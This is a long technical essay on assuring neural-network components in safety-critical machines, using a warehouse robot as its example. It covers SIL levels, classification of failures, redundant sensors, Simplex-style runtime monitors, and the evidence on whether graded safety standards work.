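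Even SW01 has levels, which grade the evidence a regulator needs from 1 to 5, mainly according to how critical the function is. Penny and colleagues warn against confusing these grades with SILs, which guide the developer's choice of practices. They also wanted the grade to reflect how novel the design was and how complicated the chain of contractors was, but could not find a method suitable for a regulation. A regulator who relies on arguments must therefore still decide how much evidence a given risk requires, possibly without a formula.

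The positions differ over when a developer has done enough. Under grading by level, a developer who has carried out the measures for SIL 2, or justified the alternatives, can normally expect approval. Under a numerical target, the developer has to pass a test at a stated level of confidence. Under an argument-based rule, an assessor can accept that the developer did both and still refuse approval, for example because the tested network is not the installed one. A good table of measures could also catch that mistake by requiring tests on the final hardware. An argument is more useful for problems that were not foreseen when the table was written.

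This freedom makes approval less predictable, and participants in ExamAI's workshop worried about inconsistent auditing, cost and scarce expertise. Adler and Klaes, writing for KAN, suggest that regulators should fix the essential claims near the top of the argument and leave the details to developers. Every maker of warehouse robots would then have to defend the same main claims but could use different measures and evidence. It is still unclear whether goal-based rules produce safer systems than prescriptive ones. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical reason to prefer either kind and reached no definitive conclusion.

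## The case for keeping the learned component out of the safety function

Adler and Klaes propose a safety argument whose first step is to ask whether a system needs a learned model at all. Some engineers ask instead whether the model has to be part of the safety function. A neural network could steer a robot, plan its route and recognize people from far away, while a conventional device with a suitable SIL stops the robot before it hits anyone. If that device is good enough by itself, engineers don't have to decide which measures make the network safe.

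### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that developers can often show that a system is safe without showing that its AI is safe. Software in a safety function needs a high level of assurance. To reach that level with a neural network, developers have to restrict the kind of network they use, how it learns or which outputs they accept. Each restriction removes some of the capability they chose AI for, and they usually chose it for reasons other than safety.

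Winther and Fredriksen's main example is a car that uses cameras and image recognition for cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane keeping and collision avoidance. They count only lane keeping and collision avoidance as safety functions, and they would build both without AI. A cable under the road could guide the car, and simple rules applied to readings from radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could trigger the brakes. AI could still make the cruise control smoother, since collision avoidance would protect against its mistakes. Nuclear plants and railways already separate protection in this way. A reactor's trip system shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous, and railway signals change to stop when certain faults occur.

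A network that performs badly then triggers the protection too often, which wastes time but injures nobody. To limit these interruptions, Winther and Fredriksen would keep the old control software on standby. A monitor watches the state of the machine and hands control to the old software before the protection has to act. They would even let the network keep learning during operation. TR 5469 is stricter, because a network that drives the robot is at usage level C.

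Some machines have no separate protection, so the control software itself has to keep them safe. If developers add a network to such a machine, they have to show that the monitor returns control to the original software in time, that this software can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the network nor the monitor can interfere with it. Winther and Fredriksen think this is feasible if the machine changes state slowly enough.

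They argue from principle and did not build or test a system. They also admit that their car example is simplified, since few roads have a guide cable. But the example shows how easily a project can make a network safety-critical without needing to.

### Confidence from understanding a design

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby explain why they would rather not rely on the network. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another n hours is about even. Aircraft makers reach much stricter targets because they also examine how the design works and conclude that it probably contains few or no faults. With good grounds for that conclusion, n hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction for about 10n hours.

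Engineers can examine a conventional design because they can state what each part does and check it. Nobody can explain in comparable detail why a network with millions of learned values will recognize a crouching person. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far short of the understanding they need. They would trust the network as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems.

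Their argument is strongest for strict targets. They describe a failure rate of about 10⁻⁶ as needing only "modest" assurance and accept that testing and operating experience can play a larger part at that level. The robot's SIL 2 limit is 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the argument is a good reason to prefer a conventional guard for the robot but doesn't rule out a learned one. Two years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends supervision during operation to complement testing and verification, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

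### Limits, envelopes and backup controllers

The simplest guard limits what the network can command. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could cap speed commands at 1.5 metres per second, and an engineer could check that code completely. But a fixed limit that is low enough to be safe near a person is needlessly low in an empty aisle. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple limits can leave the network behaving like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using a network.

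A safety envelope takes the state of the machine into account. For the robot, it consists of the combinations of speed and distance from which the brakes can still prevent a collision. A robot that moves at speed v, reacts in time t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second but only 0.34 metres from half that speed. The guard can therefore allow full speed in an empty aisle and slow the robot as it gets closer to something.

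*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes two ways to keep a machine within safe limits. A safety filter changes the network's command gradually, and only as much as safety requires. In a Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a monitor switches from the network to a simple backup controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) identifies drawbacks in both. Filters can chatter, which means their commands jump rapidly back and forth. Simplex restricts the network to states from which engineers have shown that the backup can recover, and a cautious calculation makes this set of states smaller than necessary.

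Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the switching method on a small rover that drives along a corridor. A neural network steers, and a monitor that uses only lidar runs in an isolated part of the same computer. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stops it until a person allows it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

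They made the side safety zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. A different network might need larger zones, so even this simple guard depended on the speed limit of the network it supervised.

### Adding a laser scanner to the robot

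Developers can also use redundant channels, which detect the same danger in different ways. Suppose the robot has a laser scanner as well as the camera and network, and either channel can stop it. The network misses one person in 1,000. The scanner misses one in 10,000, perhaps because a low pallet hides their legs. If the misses are independent, the rate at which both channels miss the same person is

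10 encounters an hour × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ an hour

This is 10,000 times better than the network alone. It still doesn't quite meet SIL 2, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁶, and it leaves no allowance for faults in the brake circuit.

Now suppose the scanner also misses 1% of the people the network misses:

10 encounters an hour × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ an hour

This is a hundred times the SIL 2 limit and ten times the SIL 1 limit. The scanner may still miss only one person in 10,000 overall, with a tenth of its misses now coinciding with the network's. Testing each channel separately would give the same results in both cases.

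*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that channels share failures because some situations are difficult for any channel. A person the network has missed is more likely to be hard to detect, perhaps because they are crouching behind a pallet, so the scanner is more likely to miss them too. Shared failures are common even in conventional equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It estimated that 11% to 20% of failures, depending on the equipment, had a cause shared with similar components, whereas an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. A camera and a laser scanner should share fewer failures than two gas detectors of the same type, but 1% is not a pessimistic assumption.

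The developers would find it hard to show that the scanner shares few enough of the network's misses. The brake circuit serves both channels and uses 10⁻⁷ per hour of the limit, so the scanner may miss no more than nine in 100,000 of the people the network misses. To be 95% confident of this, the developers would need the scanner to detect about 33,000 such people in a row. In ordinary operation, that would take 33 million encounters, slightly more than the 30 million needed to test a single detector against the whole SIL 2 limit. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise see no feasible way to validate that channels fail independently, although they think developers can establish modest confidence that they do.

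Littlewood and Rushby show that one channel's probability of failure can be multiplied by the probability that the other has a design fault, when the other is so simple that it may have none. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of software, which must fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and a much simpler hard-wired system. Either can shut down the reactor. If assessors know that the simple system has a 1% chance of containing a design fault, the probability that both systems fail is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand, even if a faulty simple system would fail every time the software did. The multiplication is valid because a difficult demand makes failure more likely but doesn't affect whether the design contains a fault. The robot's developers can't use this reasoning for their scanner, because they already know that it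 misses some people.

The network can stay out of the safety function only if the scanner meets the target alone. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, the scanner would fail 10⁻³ times an hour, a thousand times the SIL 2 limit. An engineer who applied the limit only to hardware faults might overlook these failures, because nothing in the scanner has broken. The developers could add a second scanner at a greater height, or the warehouse could keep low pallets out of the aisles. Relying on the network to detect the people the scanner misses would make it part of the safety function again.

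### What a conventional guard costs

A guard that cannot distinguish harmless situations from dangerous ones intervenes too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a lidar guard in a driving simulator where the learned driving system was made to ignore a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it every time and the guarded car always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the unguarded car finished all ten runs, but the guarded car finished only one.

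Bansal and colleagues then let the guard use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes were, and the car finished seven runs in ten. They prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is correct. But the guard then depends on a learned component, which its designers had wanted to avoid. In another simulator, the guard reported the obstacle to the route planner, which could then choose a new path, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The guarantee applies only to obstacles stationary or moving away, so it would not protect someone who walked into the robot's path.

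Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers to reduce abrupt stops, as in nuclear power stations, where a limitation system gently corrects the plant before the shutdown system has to act. The robot's network could likewise slow it down when it recognizes someone in the distance. If the network misses one person in 1,000, the scanner has to act about once in 100 hours instead of ten times an hour. The warehouse runs more smoothly, but the safety calculation is still based on the scanner having to act ten times an hour.

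Some tasks are much harder to protect with a conventional guard than others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace, which an ordinary navigation system can enforce. They also suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could have its own track. A car in city traffic is much harder to guard, because the guard has to know where other people are and what they might do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at intersections.

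A more capable guard would probably need learned perception of its own. If it relied on the main system's perception, both would miss the same pedestrians. Separate sensors help only if the software combines their data well. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path.

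The guard also needs a safe state to bring the machine to. Stopping is usually safe for the warehouse robot, but not if it blocks a fire exit during an evacuation. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. Nesti and colleagues also tested their method on an upright pendulum, which falls over without constant control, so the backup had to be a second working controller. The monitor had to switch to it before the pendulum leaned too far to recover.

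### What is left for levels and arguments

If the scanner can protect people without the network, the existing levels cover most of what remains. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, developers can treat a learned component as not safety-related if it is sufficiently independent of the mechanism that monitors it. The monitor then takes on the SIL first assigned to the learned component. The robot's scanner, stop logic and brake circuit would have to meet SIL 2, and the developers could apply the tables to the kind of equipment they were written for.

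The developers still have to argue that the network cannot interfere with the scanner. If both use the same computer, a heavy load from the network might delay the stop signal. They also have to show that the scanner covers every relevant hazard. A scanner at the front won't protect someone standing beside the robot when it turns, and a beam near the floor won't detect a person leaning into the path of an overhanging load. The scanner's SIL doesn't establish that it covers these hazards, so the developers have to justify its placement and coverage for their own robot and warehouse.

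If the scanner cannot meet the target alone, the developers must still make a claim about the network, though a narrower one. If the scanner misses one person in 10,000, the network must detect all but about nine in 10,000 of the people the scanner misses. About 3,300 staged trials without a miss would support this claim at 95% confidence, compared with 33 million encounters in ordinary operation. However, the people the scanner misses are likely to be difficult cases, and the network would have to do slightly better on them than it does on average. The developers would also need good reasons to believe that the people in the trials resemble those the scanner misses in the warehouse.

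## Whether faults in learned components are systematic, random or neither

If the robot's network has to stay in the safety function, its developers need to know which IEC 61508 rules apply to its errors. Under the standard, engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures and follow tables of development measures for systematic failures. Braband and Schäbe classify a network's errors as random, while Kläs and colleagues classify them as systematic, but both groups want a numerical target.

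### Applying the definitions to a missed person

Suppose a worker in a grey coat crouches in the aisle to pick up a screw, and the robot's network doesn't detect them. The camera and computer are working properly and no part has degraded, so this is not a random hardware failure by the standard's definition. It would be one if a worn memory chip had caused the missed detection by corrupting some of the network's stored values.

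A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a certain cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or a similar factor can remove. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) agrees with Kläs and colleagues that a trained network is deterministic, because once it stops learning it always gives the same answer for the same image. Earlier images can't alter the result either, because the usual networks for images keep no memory of them. The missed worker also fits the rest of the definition, because a new computer with the same network would miss the same worker, so the developers would have to change the training data, the network or the camera.

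In practice, the failure may be hard to reproduce. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, and the rounding can change the result for a borderline image. A camera also never records exactly the same image twice, so the network might detect the worker after they move a hand. But intermittent failures can be systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. The mistake is in the code from the start, even if the program runs correctly a thousand times before it causes a failure.

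The "certain cause" is harder to identify in a network. Engineers could find the number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5, but nobody can point to the value in a network that makes it miss a crouching worker. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, connect this with the lack of a specification. Developers can attach a requirement to each unit of ordinary software and trace it, whereas the requirements on a network exist only implicitly, in its training data. The cause may be that the developers had too few images of crouching people, or that the network is too small. The same images in a different order might also have produced a network that detected this worker and missed another, as the Cambridge group's work on training order showed.

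Repairs are also less certain. Suppose the old network missed ten people in a set of recorded encounters, and the retrained one misses four, including two whom the old one detected. Retraining has removed eight errors and added two. Programmers also create new bugs when they fix old ones, but they can often prove that the corrected line cannot fail in the old way. The network's developers know only that it now detects eight of the ten recorded people it used to miss.

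These objections show that the cause is hard to find and remove, but not that there isn't one. The definition ends with "other relevant factors", which is broad enough to include training data and the training process. Missing the worker is therefore a systematic failure under IEC 61508. TR 5469 likewise extends the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures to AI and doesn't add a third class of failure.

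### Two senses of "random"

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of the word "random". In the standard, it describes hardware failures that result from physical degradation and happen at unpredictable times. In statistics, it can describe any event that can't be predicted individually, such as who will walk down the aisle tomorrow. A network's errors are random only in the statistical sense.

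Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, draws a similar distinction for hardware. Systematic failures are deterministic only in that they have a well-defined cause. As with software, the surroundings trigger them at unpredictable times. For example, a device that cannot withstand a temperature in its specification will fail when the weather gets hot enough. Systematic and random failures can also overlap. If a designer makes a part too thin, it may fail from fatigue, which is a random failure mechanism introduced by a design error.

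Pai's formula for a network's probability of failure shows where the chance comes in:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the network f gives a wrong answer for x and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Only Pr(x) involves chance. Suppose the network misses everyone who crouches in a grey coat and nobody else, and one encounter in 1,000 involves such a person. The probability of failure is then 10⁻³. If the company gives all its staff yellow vests, and the network detects everyone who wears one, the probability falls to zero although the network hasn't changed.

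Conventional software, like a learned component, has a failure rate that makes sense only for a given distribution of inputs. The number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small enough. The larger difference between conventional software and learned components is the number of faults that remain. Developers of conventional software hope to leave so few that they can neglect them, but a network that misses one person in 1,000 fails too often for developers to neglect its faults.

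Braband and Schäbe also see chance in the training, because developers fit a network to a sample of data and another sample would have given it different values. Chance does affect which network developers obtain, but this doesn't justify Braband and Schäbe's reference to "a random behavior of the software itself", because a finished network behaves in a fixed way. Some AI programs do draw random numbers to choose their output. Language models often work like this, and they are among the systems Khlaaf has in mind when describing machine learning as non-deterministic. This randomness comes from a design decision, not from worn hardware.

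Failures cannot always be treated as statistically random. A change in conditions can alter a failure rate, but Schäbe warns that some influences, such as a hacker, leave no meaningful rate at all. In the warehouse, a thief who has learned which clothes the network misses will wear them, so a miss rate measured on ordinary staff cannot be used to estimate how often it will miss the thief.

### What the random model can hide

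Engineers can apply the mathematics of random failures to a network if they remember that its errors may cluster. Pai's example is a warning system for taxiing aircraft, in which a network looks for no-entry signs in camera images and other software alerts the crew. The system must not fail to confirm a sign in more than one taxi operation in 5,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴). As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines twelve images, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.

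Pai treats the images as independent trials, each with a probability p that the network misses the sign. The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images, which has the probability

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. If p is 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. It seems that a network can miss a sign in one image out of ten and still be good enough.

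But images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose one sign in ten is dirty, and the network misses dirty signs in all twelve images but never misses a clean one. It still misses the sign in only 10% of images, but the system now fails for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai therefore assumes independence only to set the requirements. Testers have to check the finished system on realistic sequences of images, against both the limit for single images and the limit for the whole sequence. The network in this example would meet the single-image limit but exceed the sequence limit.

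Khlaaf objects to this kind of analysis altogether, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the design problems behind systematic failures. Khlaaf also considers fault trees unsuitable for AI, whereas Pai includes the network in one, under the label of insufficient performance.

The claim of infeasibility is right for very strict targets but too broad for lax ones. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent, representative images are enough to estimate the network's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a probability of 99.9%. Khlaaf's other criticism is stronger. If the network misses one sign in ten and all the missed signs are dirty, developers who look only at the miss rate won't know what to fix.

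### Functional insufficiency

The car industry uses another term, "functional insufficiency", when a function works as designed but isn't good enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) explains that in ISO 21448 the term means a limitation that stays hidden until a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes it. Such a limitation can exist without a broken part or a bug in the code. For the robot, the crouching worker's grey coat could be a triggering condition.

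ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficient specifications from insufficient performance. If the developers never decided whether the robot should stop for a person who is almost completely hidden, the specification is insufficient. If they decided that it should, and the network misses such people anyway, its performance is insufficient. It may sometimes be unclear whether the network made a mistake at all. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls a subject "vague" if questions about it don't always have a definite answer. When only the tip of a boot shows behind a pallet, two careful people may disagree about whether the image contains a person.

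Investigators have to find the root cause of a failure before they can classify it in this scheme. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the scheme to the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. A light detector that loses sensitivity is a random hardware failure, a crash of the sensor's built-in software is a systematic failure, and poor performance in airborne spray or dust is a functional insufficiency. Some failures are harder to classify. If a sensor loses its calibration as it ages, the fault may come under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, depending on the safety analysis. If a lens cracks and moisture condenses inside it, a hardware fault and the weather have both contributed. So when the robot misses a worker because its lens has misted up, somebody has to check the lens for cracks to classify the failure.

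The car industry treats functional insufficiency as a separate class because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The definitions in IEC 61508 contain no such division. When a detector performs too poorly, only a change to its design or data can remove the cause, so the poor performance fits the definition of systematic failure. It is therefore more accurate to treat functional insufficiency as a kind of systematic failure than as something neither systematic nor random. The term is still useful for getting developers to look for triggering conditions in the warehouse as well as defects in the code.

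It is also compatible with numerical targets. Burton and Herd consider a learned component acceptably safe if

Pr(guarantee met | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion. For the robot, the guarantee might be that the network detects the person, and the assumptions might include a clean lens and a certain minimum of light. Developers rarely know the true distribution of inputs, so they estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of test samples. This gives every sample the same weight. In the earlier example of a warehouse with mostly bright encounters, a test with equal numbers of bright and dim ones would put the miss rate at more than four times its true value. Here the test is too pessimistic, but with too few dim encounters it would be too optimistic. Burton and Herd expect developers to close this "assurance gap" with both statistics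 and qualitative arguments.

### Uncertainty-related failure and λ_AI

The German electrical engineering association VDE has gone further in VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a series of rules for developing "autonomous/cognitive systems". The series has a class of uncertainty-related failures and a measure for them, λ_AI.

Putzer and Wozniak describe the framework behind it, in which AI is a third kind of technology alongside hardware and software. For each type of AI, such as neural networks trained on labelled examples, developers follow a "blueprint", or template process. They start from the component's requirements and a required performance level, and deliver the component with its λ_AI. Putzer and Wozniak call λ_AI a "confidence level" that is conceptually similar to λ, the failure rate of hardware, but must be calculated differently. They left that calculation and a fuller definition to later papers.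 Braband and Schäbe complained in the same year that λ_AI had no concise definition.

The comparison with hardware is confusing because a confidence level and a failure rate are different quantities. The robot's designers can add the network's failures per hour to the hardware's 8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, but they cannot add a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that the network's rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying Pai's probability of failure by the number of encounters an hour would give λ_AI the same unit as λ. A network that missed one person in 1,000 would then have a λ_AI of 10⁻² an hour in this warehouse, and possibly a very different one elsewhere.

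A number such as λ_AI would also omit much of the uncertainty about the network. Burton and Herd use the economist Sheila Dow's four-level scale of uncertainty. Numbers can describe the lower two levels, which are the natural variation in outcomes and the statistical confidence in an estimate. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, for instance whether the test images resemble the warehouse. A developer who overlooked the night shift when collecting those images could still report a very low λ_AI. At the fourth level, people cannot even assume that they understand how the situation works and have to rely mainly on judgement.

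### What each classification implies

Each classification leads most naturally to a different mix of rules, numbers and arguments:

| Classification | Level tables | Numerical targets | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic failure | Apply, with added measures for data and training | Possible, but not customary for software | Must show that the measures find and remove the faults that matter |
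| Random failure | Apply to the code around the network | Central, since errors use up part of the failure budget | Must show that the model of chance fits and the data represent real use |
| Functional insufficiency | Can require a search for triggering conditions but cannot list them for every site | Possible, as an acceptance criterion | Central, since developers must justify the specification and the search |
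| Uncertainty-related failure | A blueprint for each type of AI guides development | λ_AI, if developers agree how to calculate it | An assurance case must connect the process, the number and the intended use |

Faults in learned components fit the definition of systematic faults best, but that doesn't settle which rules should apply to them. Engineers don't usually set numerical targets for systematic failures because, as Schäbe explains, the measures against them are supposed to make them rare enough to neglect. That reason doesn't hold when a network's errors are frequent. Developers then have good reason to apply measures against the errors, because they have causes in the data and design, and also to quantify the miss rate, because some errors will remain.

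Aviation engineers currently set numerical objectives for hardware and levels of development rigour for software, and Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. The car industry combines its two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, in a similar way. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends both for AI, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

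How a fault is classified matters most in practice after a failure. A cracked solder joint disables one robot, and a technician can replace the part. But if a network fails to detect a worker in a grey coat, every robot with the same network is likely to miss that worker in the same conditions. The operator should slow or stop the whole fleet until the developers know which people the network misses. An operator who treated the miss as a random failure might replace one camera, count one failure towards the permitted failure rate and leave the other robots running with the same fault.

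## Whether measures prescribed by level produce the expected safety

If a network's errors are systematic, IEC 61508 directs its developers to a table of measures. The table is useful only if teams that carry out the SIL 2 measures usually produce components dependable enough for SIL 2, and the standard never states this as a testable claim. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard. A committee therefore needs to know whether the existing tables work for ordinary programs before it writes one for neural networks.

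### More objectives and lower failure rates

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asked whether risk really varies with the level to which people develop software. Aviation shows why the answer isn't obvious. Regulators accept a set of guidelines called DO-178B as a way to gain approval for aircraft software. It lists objectives for developers, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing each one into the code, and the number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives these figures:

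| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |

The tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but Level A has only one more objective. The count may understate the difference, because people outside the development team have to carry out some of the objectives. Even so, all the objectives concern whether the code is correct, and Rushby finds it unclear why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by any particular factor.

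Rushby's answer uses the same idea as the Sizewell B calculation: extra evidence makes it more likely that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The probability of a failure is then

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Suppose imperfect software of a certain kind fails on one demand in 10,000. If one level's methods leave a 1% chance that the software is imperfect, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ per demand. A level with a failure limit a hundred times stricter would have to reduce the chance of imperfection to 0.01%. More reviews could therefore lower the failure rate by making perfection more likely, but somebody still has to find out how likely it is at each level.

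This reasoning doesn't work for the robot's detector, just as it doesn't for its scanner, because the developers already know that the detector misses some people. Extra measures can help only by making the misses rarer, and a committee would need to know how large that effect is.

### Avionics code at Levels A and B

One set of data seemed to answer McDermid's question. British analysts examined military avionics software by static analysis, which means studying code without running it. The programs had between 3,000 and 300,000 lines and did jobs ranging from flight control to anti-skid braking. German and Mooney presented the work at a safety conference in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001), and German published an article based on it, *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003).

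German reported no discernible difference between Level A and Level B code. This was surprising because Level A requires a demanding kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. The programming language seemed to matter much more:

| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 on average, 500 in the worst program |
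| Ada | 25 on average, 50 in the worst program |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 on average |

Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. A 10,000-line Ada program with the average anomaly rate would contain 250 anomalies, of which two or three would matter for safety. Level B code could therefore contain twice as many dangerous faults as Level A code without any visible difference in the total number of anomalies.

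The comparison has a more serious flaw, according to Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams of analysts. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a mailing-list discussion, Daniels (2019) identifies the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, and says that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The analysis therefore could not show whether Level A's extra testing removes faults. The teams also counted every anomaly, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software. The engineer responsible for checking compliance rejected it, and Daniels recalls that Lockheed eventually used another supplier's software.

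Daniels wrote more than twenty years after the event, but had personally analysed that worst program. Martyn Thomas, who co-edited a major American report on software dependability, replied that German's article "certainly misled me".

Daniels accepts that the SPARK code had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, and Ada fewer than C. But there was only one SPARK program, and another participant in the discussion asked whether the better results came from the language or the programmers. The data are therefore weak evidence about languages and almost no evidence for or against levels. McDermid's question was still open in 2014, when he proposed a new study of it at a workshop on whether software safety standards work.

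### What a good service record can show

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers who organized that workshop, describe it in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. They find little compelling evidence that the standards are effective overall, and note that supporters often point to the safety record of the industries that use them. In aviation, that record is impressive. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Computerized terrain warnings have also largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground, which once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

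Since then, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a software function called MCAS pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby list these crashes among system failures, which often arise when components meet their requirements but interact in ways nobody anticipated. Meeting DO-178B's objectives involves checking software against its requirements, which gives little protection when the requirements are wrong.

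Even a perfect record would not show which measures caused it. Rushby suggests several other explanations. Aviation investigates every accident and incident, and its designs change slowly. A few experienced companies build the systems, and aircraft makers work closely with their suppliers. Some of the workshop's participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards.

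Graded standards have a much worse record in computer security. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the report that Thomas co-edited, calls security certification "a dismal failure". The main scheme, the Common Criteria, has seven levels, and each higher level demands more documentation and testing. A software company typically hires a contractor to write the required documents about a product that already exists. Evaluators then study the documents and can approve the product without understanding in depth how it works. The National Research Council based this account on presentations and a users' forum, not on measurements, and the comparison with safety may be imperfect because security products face deliberate attackers. Still, a scheme can evidently have carefully graded requirements without making its products secure.

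A good safety record may also depend heavily on what engineers do after a failure. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that testing can usually establish a dangerous failure rate no lower than about 10⁻⁴ an hour. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed that often, and every failure were fatal, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual figure was about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. Either the software is far more reliable than tests can show, or something else prevents its failures from causing accidents.

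Bishop shows how much the second explanation could account for. If engineers try to remove a fault after each failure, and the fleet stays on the ground while they do so, then over the fleet's lifetime

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

where N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc the probability that a dangerous failure leads to an accident, and p_fix the probability that an attempt to remove the fault succeeds. With one fault, a p_acc of 0.001 and a p_fix of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 accidents. If aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, it rises to about 0.02.

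Bishop converts this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour over five years of sales. The paper's formula for fleet growth gives half the operating hours used in that conversion, so the rate should be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. That is still almost 40,000 times lower than the software's failure rate of 10⁻⁴. An industry could therefore have an excellent accident record even if its software fails far more often than the target allows. Bishop finds "very little empirical evidence" that following the SIL 4 requirements leads to a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

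Robots with neural networks would benefit less from repairs. Suppose a detector misses 200 kinds of people, a bumper prevents nine injuries in ten, and retraining fixes each kind of miss half the time. The formula then allows up to 40 injuries, even if retraining never introduces a new fault. The measures in a table for networks would have to prevent more failures in advance, because the industry could not rely on correcting a few remaining faults one at a time.

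### The effect of measures on neural networks

A committee writing such a table can't take its benchmark from IEC 61508 because, as Adler and Klaes point out, existing standards don't specify how effective their software measures are. It also can't assume that a measure will have the same effect in a neural network as in conventional software. Graydon and Holloway give the older example of a ban on most backward jumps, which may have prevented errors in assembly language but makes no sense for most modern languages.

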